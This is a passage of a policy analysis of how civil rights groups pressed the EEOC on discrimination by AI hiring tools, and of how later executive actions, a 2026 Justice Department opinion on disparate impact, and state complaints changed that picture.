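| Informal guidance for employers and vendors | Published technical assistance on the ADA and Title VII | "An important first step"; wanted more detail and a Commission vote |
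| Revised Uniform Guidelines | Left them unchanged | Not among the nine requests |
| A wider definition of "applicant" | Named targeted job advertisements in its enforcement plan | Welcomed this; asked again for a new rule |
| Records of accommodations, and disability data from employers | Had not required either | Asked again, and called the records more urgent |
| Workshops and public meetings | Held listening sessions, field-office panels and a hearing | Found them valuable; wanted more |

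Technical studies and Commissioner charges had been central to the 2021 memo, but the groups now put them in the longer-term list without giving a reason. Studies had become somewhat easier because the OFCCP had started to require federal contractors to provide information about automated tools during audits. The groups had asked for something similar in 2021, and they now suggested that the EEOC use the results. The law keeps Commissioner charges confidential, so the groups could not tell from the public record whether any commissioner had already filed one over hiring software.

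The groups did not explain why they had dropped their call to revise the Uniform Guidelines either. They may have concluded that new guidance would be quicker. In testimony a year earlier, Moore had criticised the Guidelines as dated but had already proposed to start filling the gaps with guidance on Title VII and age discrimination.

Rules on workplace surveillance were a new request. Some employers use software to track workers and flag unusual behaviour, including breaks. A pregnant or disabled worker may be legally entitled to extra breaks, but the software may still count them against the worker. The groups wanted the EEOC to explain how discrimination law applies to these systems, and to say that employers should tell workers about the monitoring and how to request accommodations.

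The EEOC partly met some of these requests in 2024. In April it published a short handout for workers on AI, and in December it published a fact sheet on wearable devices that track employees.

### The Workday brief

The EEOC took up vendors' liability in court instead of issuing guidance. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a mental illness, had sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He alleged that the software had led employers to reject him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge in California dismissed his complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it.

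In a brief filed on April 9, the EEOC (2024) argued that Mobley had plausibly alleged three grounds on which discrimination law could cover Workday:

- It was an employment agency, which regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers.
- It was an indirect employer, able to interfere with an applicant's access to a job at another company.
- It was an agent, to which employers had delegated part of their hiring.

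The agency took no position on whether Workday had discriminated, as Government Executive's *EEOC says HR software company Workday should face bias claims in lawsuit* (2024) noted.

The brief went further than the technical assistance, which had focused on employers' responsibility for their vendors' tools. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*, the commissioners seemed to disagree on the issue. In its reply to the brief, Workday said the EEOC was "armed with no case, no statutory language, and no guidance". The groups had asked for that guidance in January, partly because they thought courts would find it useful.

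On July 12, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency (See and Tyman, 2024). It allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

The six groups had raised the same three grounds in their letter, eleven weeks before the EEOC filed its brief. But Mobley had already relied on all three in his lawsuit, which the groups cited. The EEOC could have taken the grounds directly from the lawsuit, so the overlap does not prove that the letter influenced the brief.

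### How much of this was the groups' doing?

The clearest sign that the groups influenced the EEOC is a phrase that appears in both their July 2021 memo and the agency's October announcement. In the memo, the groups urged agencies to collect information on the "adoption, design, and impact" of hiring technologies. The EEOC, which had received the memo, said it would look into the "adoption, design, and impact" of such technologies. This could be a coincidence, but whoever drafted the announcement had probably read the memo or spoken to someone who had. The shared wording is good evidence that the groups shaped one of the five plans, but it does not show that the EEOC would have had no initiative without them.

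The groups wrote in 2024 that the initiative's team had met regularly with civil rights, workers' rights and other organisations. But the EEOC also heard from the groups' opponents, inviting representatives of management as well as civil rights organisations to a session on its enforcement priorities in September 2022 (EEOC, *Meeting of September 22, 2022*, 2022).

The EEOC had several other reasons to act. It had been examining the subject since its 2016 meeting, and it announced the initiative as a continuation of that work. Ten senators had questioned it in December 2020, and it got a new chair in January 2021. Commissioner Keith Sonderling, a Republican, published a newspaper article on AI in hiring and civil rights five weeks before the initiative began. In 2023, he told a Federalist Society audience that employers could not blame a computer for discriminatory decisions, according to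 the Washington Examiner's *Employers are liable for discriminatory hiring learned by artificial intelligence*.

Representative Bobby Scott, who chaired the House committee responsible for labor issues, also urged Burrows to address automated systems in the enforcement plan and to publish more guidance on Title VII. The EEOC later did both.

These causes are hard to separate from the groups' own work. The senators had cited *Help Wanted*, and Upturn and the Leadership Conference had lobbied a subcommittee of Scott's committee in 2020. The groups may therefore have prompted some of the pressure from Congress, although neither letter proves it.

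The EEOC's internal politics probably also affected which requests succeeded. Republicans held a majority on the Commission when the initiative began and when the disability guidance came out. Burrows could issue technical assistance and organise listening sessions without winning a vote, but she would have had to win one to revise the Uniform Guidelines or require employers to keep new records.

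## How much of what the groups won lasted?

In a January 2024 letter, the ACLU and five other groups asked the EEOC to go beyond non-binding technical assistance on AI and issue formal guidance or rules "backed by a vote of the full Commission". They argued that courts would then be more likely to adopt the EEOC's reading of the law, and that employers would have a much stronger incentive to follow it. They also wanted more detail, such as how often an employer should retest a tool and how to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative has "comparable validity".

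The EEOC could have acted on this in 2024, when Democrats held three of its five seats, but it never put AI guidance to a vote. In January 2025 President Trump made Andrea Lucas, a Republican commissioner, acting chair and removed Burrows and another Democrat from the Commission.

### The AI guidance and Executive Order 14281

The EEOC took its technical assistance on AI and Title VII off its website that same month. Neither Burrows, who had published the document, nor her successor, who removed it, needed a vote to do so. *When Machines Discriminate*, a January 2026 report that the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains wrote for the Leadership Conference, lists the document among those that agencies removed in the administration's first days. The report links to a copy on the website of the ACLU's Massachusetts affiliate.

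Removing the guidance from the EEOC's website did not change the law. Employers were as liable for a discriminatory tool as before, but they could no longer go there to find the agency's explanation of how to check for one.

Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed on April 23, 2025, had a larger effect. Its stated goal was to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Bains, it directed the EEOC and other agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement, and pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing consent decrees. In September 2025, an internal memo instructed EEOC field offices to close their pending disparate impact charges by the end of the month. The workers who had filed those charges could still sue on their own.

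The Strategic Enforcement Plan had made hiring technology a priority until 2028, but it did not oblige later officials to bring any particular case. The order also directed the agency to set aside the main legal theory used against software that discriminates without anyone intending it. The EEOC could still pursue a company that wrote an age limit into its software, as iTutorGroup allegedly did, or one that refused to accommodate a disabled applicant. But it brings few lawsuits overall. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, roughly as many as the year before.

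### The Justice Department's opinion

On February 2, 2026, Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on June 9 with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concluded that they were not.

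The office reasoned that almost every job requirement excludes some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over such differences has a reason to adjust its hiring until they disappear, which means making decisions because of race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office argued that it also forbids the government to pressure private employers into doing so.

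The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion sued and won.

The office proposed keeping disparate impact in Title VII as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and it narrowed each stage of a case to fit that purpose.

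| Stage | The usual approach | The opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a disparity | The applicant shows that a practice disproportionately excludes a group | The applicant must also allege specific facts about the cause from the start, and prove them later |
| Justifying the practice | The employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed job-related; a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful |
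| Offering an alternative | The applicant needs one only if the employer has justified the practice | The applicant always needs one, and it must work equally well, including on cost |

All three changes would make cases about hiring software harder to win. Even Upturn's researchers had not been able to see how employers scored applicants. Until a court ordered the company to hand over records, an ordinary applicant would struggle to identify which part of the software caused a disparity.

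The second change would make the groups' long argument about correlation largely irrelevant, because if the law presumes that tests are job-related, an employer may not have to show even a correlation.

A dispute about student loans shows how demanding the third change is. Bains describes how Upstart, which uses AI to decide on loans, appointed a civil rights law firm to monitor its lending model. The monitor found versions of the model that would reduce racial disparities, but Upstart refused to adopt them because they predicted repayment less accurately. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy too small to matter in practice. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's test, a reasonable disagreement about effectiveness is enough for the company to win. The groups had asked the EEOC in 2024 to explain when an alternative had comparable validity, which would have left more room for small losses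 of accuracy like this one.

The office also attacked the Uniform Guidelines directly. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that relates test scores to job performance, and between 19 and 25 for the other two kinds of validity study. The Guidelines call for such studies only if a hiring process has an adverse impact, but the office argued that employers have to analyse their results by race to find out whether it does.

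The complaint about complexity is reasonable, and the groups themselves had wanted to rewrite the Guidelines in 2021. But one of the opinion's examples weakens its argument that the rules overburden employers. As an example of how costly litigation over validity can be, it cites the 2016 police promotion case that Upturn had used to show how little evidence courts accept, and the employer won that case. For its claim that the rules push employers into racial decisions, the opinion cites court cases and legal scholarship but no data on how often employers make such decisions.

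The opinion guides federal agencies, but it cannot amend Title VII and does not bind judges. Disparate impact remains in the statute, and applicants can still ask a court to apply it in the usual way. The opinion expressly leaves age discrimination aside, and it does not address the ADA.

The Justice Department nevertheless presented it as a practical change for employers, saying in a press release that businesses could use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII simply because different groups of people got different results. An employer that relied on that assurance could still lose a private lawsuit.

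### The case for disparate impact

*When Machines Discriminate* appeared five months before the opinion, so it responds to the executive order instead. But the order contains the same constitutional argument as the opinion, and much of the response applies to both. Bains, who had worked on racial justice in the Biden White House, thanked Burrows and Yang for their comments on the report.

Bains argued that the order misdescribed the law in three ways:

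1. It claimed that any difference in outcomes creates a presumption of discrimination. In fact, an applicant has to show a significant disparity, and employers acting in good faith can usually justify their practices.
2. It claimed that employers have to engage in "racial balancing". But an employer that drops a pointless requirement is removing a barrier without choosing anyone by race, and Title VII itself forbids quotas.
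3. It claimed that disparate impact is unconstitutional. That idea comes from an opinion Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* for himself alone. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although several outside briefs had urged it to find them unconstitutional.

Bains argued that New Haven lost *Ricci* because it had not properly checked whether its exam was job-related or whether a fairer one existed, and that the law therefore already punishes an employer that discards results merely because of their racial pattern. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that the city had felt pressure to discard the results even though it would probably not have been liable for using them. Both points are sound. An employer can misjudge its legal risk and discriminate as a result, but that is also a reason to give employers clearer guidance, which the civil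 rights groups had been requesting for years.

They also disagree about the 2015 housing case. Bains reads it as rejecting the constitutional objection, while the office stresses the Court's warning that disparate impact needs limits to avoid "serious constitutional questions". The office also had a newer precedent, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act applies only if the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Bains wrote before that decision. The case concerned voting, and much now depends on whether judges extend the ruling to employment.

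*Mobley v. Workday* is the clearest example of why disparate impact claims matter for hiring software. The judge dismissed Derek Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had too little evidence of intent, but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. Few applicants could show what a vendor intended. Bains adds that a disparate impact suit can sometimes uncover intentional discrimination, because it gives applicants access to company records.

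### Would formal guidance have lasted?

A Commission vote can delay a reversal but not prevent it, as events since 2025 show. In 2012 the EEOC voted to adopt formal guidance on how employers should use arrest and conviction records, and the groups wanted the AI guidance to have the same status. The 2012 guidance lasted 21 months after Trump took office in 2025, while the technical assistance on Title VII disappeared within days.

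Some of the delay was an unintended result of Trump's removals, which left the Commission with two members, one fewer than it needs to hold a vote, until October 2025. Once the agency moved against the 2012 guidance, it acted quickly. The White House budget office, which reviews agency regulations, received a draft final rule on October 6, 2026, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records* (2026). Two days later, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported the Commission's vote. The agency had announced the revocation by the end of the month, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

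The EEOC had already rescinded several other formal documents, which were decades old and dealt with voluntary affirmative action. It announced this on June 30, three weeks after the Justice Department's opinion (Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its binding rules on disparate impact for organisations that receive federal money, which had been in place for over 50 years. Bains points out that the repeal took effect immediately and that the department did not seek public comment.

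The Uniform Guidelines are harder to rescind because four federal agencies adopted them together. But in October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines remained in force during the review. If they are rescinded, the four-fifths rule will lose its official source, and employers will lose the main federal text on how to validate a hiring test.

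A separate proposal would reduce what the EEOC knows about employers. On July 21, 2026, the agency voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1, the annual form it has required since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, use it to report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. In 2021, the groups had asked for the form to cover disability as well.

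Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the EEOC argued the demographic data was unnecessary for enforcement and not worth the burden on employers. Lucas, by then the chair, said the reports might encourage employers to discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, the only remaining Democrat, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, noted that the EEOC had used the reports to set priorities and inform some investigations.

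The form counts employees, not applicants, so it could never show which tool had rejected which applicants. But investigators could use it to find a company whose workforce looked very different from its competitors'. The public had until August 24 to comment, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion article defending the form. The proposal needs final approval before it takes effect.

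The groups had said that courts would be more likely to adopt formal guidance, but had not promised that it would survive a hostile administration. There is some historical support for their claim about courts. In 1966 and 1970 the EEOC issued guidance saying that ability tests had to measure qualities relevant to the job. The Supreme Court endorsed that view in *Griggs* in 1971 and Congress put it into law 20 years later, as Bains recounts, so the rule no longer depended on the agency.

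The AI document on Title VII was online for 20 months, which gave courts little time to adopt anything from it, whatever its status. Judges had also become less likely to follow agencies. Five months after the groups' January 2024 letter, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. Formal guidance could still have persuaded judges, but it would have carried less weight than the groups had reason to expect when they wrote.

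The judge in the *Workday* case had accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and the case continued without the EEOC's support after the agency changed direction. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim, and in July she ordered Workday to list the employers that had turned on certain AI features. The 2026 opinion does not address the age claim.

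### Congress and the states

As the EEOC moved away from their position, the groups took their demands to House Democrats. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), dated July 16, has 30 signatories, including CDT, the National Disability Rights Network and several unions. They asked for mandatory bias testing, with independent audits, for AI used in employment, housing, credit and other areas. They also wanted Congress to include disparate impact liability for both developers and users of AI in any new law.

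The letter does not mention the EEOC. Under its proposal, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the new rules, and people could also sue on their own. This would protect the rules from a change of leadership at any single agency. But the letter went to a commission of House Democrats, who were then in the minority and could not pass a law by themselves.

The signatories also urged Congress not to override state laws. Bains had called on states to adopt and enforce their own disparate impact rules, but the federal government was already trying to limit that option. The April 2025 order required the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bains thought the administration's legal arguments were weak.

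The ACLU's complaints about individual products show a similar shift. By May 2024 it had filed charges with the EEOC against the consulting company Aon and an employer that used Aon's tests, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. While those charges were pending, it also complained about Aon to the Federal Trade Commission (ACLU (2024)). In March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint with both the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had been denied a promotion at Intuit. They said Intuit had used an AI assessment from the vendor HireVue (Public Justice (2025)).

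On October 6, 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a vendor of hiring assessments. Since October 2025, the state's regulations have specifically covered discrimination by automated hiring systems, and they generally apply to employers with five or more workers (DCI Consulting's *2025 California FEHA Amendments Summary* (2026)).

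The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test that Criteria sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) says this closely resembles the tests clinicians use to diagnose autism and related conditions. An autistic applicant may score low for the same reason they would on a clinical test, so the score may reveal the disability to the employer.

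The ADA and California law forbid employers to ask about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. Until then, employers may ask only whether an applicant can do the work. The ACLU argues that Emotify is probably a prohibited inquiry or examination, even though none of its questions mentions a disability.

This argument does not require a statistical comparison between groups, so it avoids the dispute over disparate impact. It also suits a condition like autism, which an ordinary audit could easily miss. But even if Emotify resembles a diagnostic test, the department would still have to decide whether it reveals a disability or only measures a skill that some disabled people find difficult. Even if it only measures a skill, Criteria's customers could face a claim that the test screens out autistic people who could do the job.
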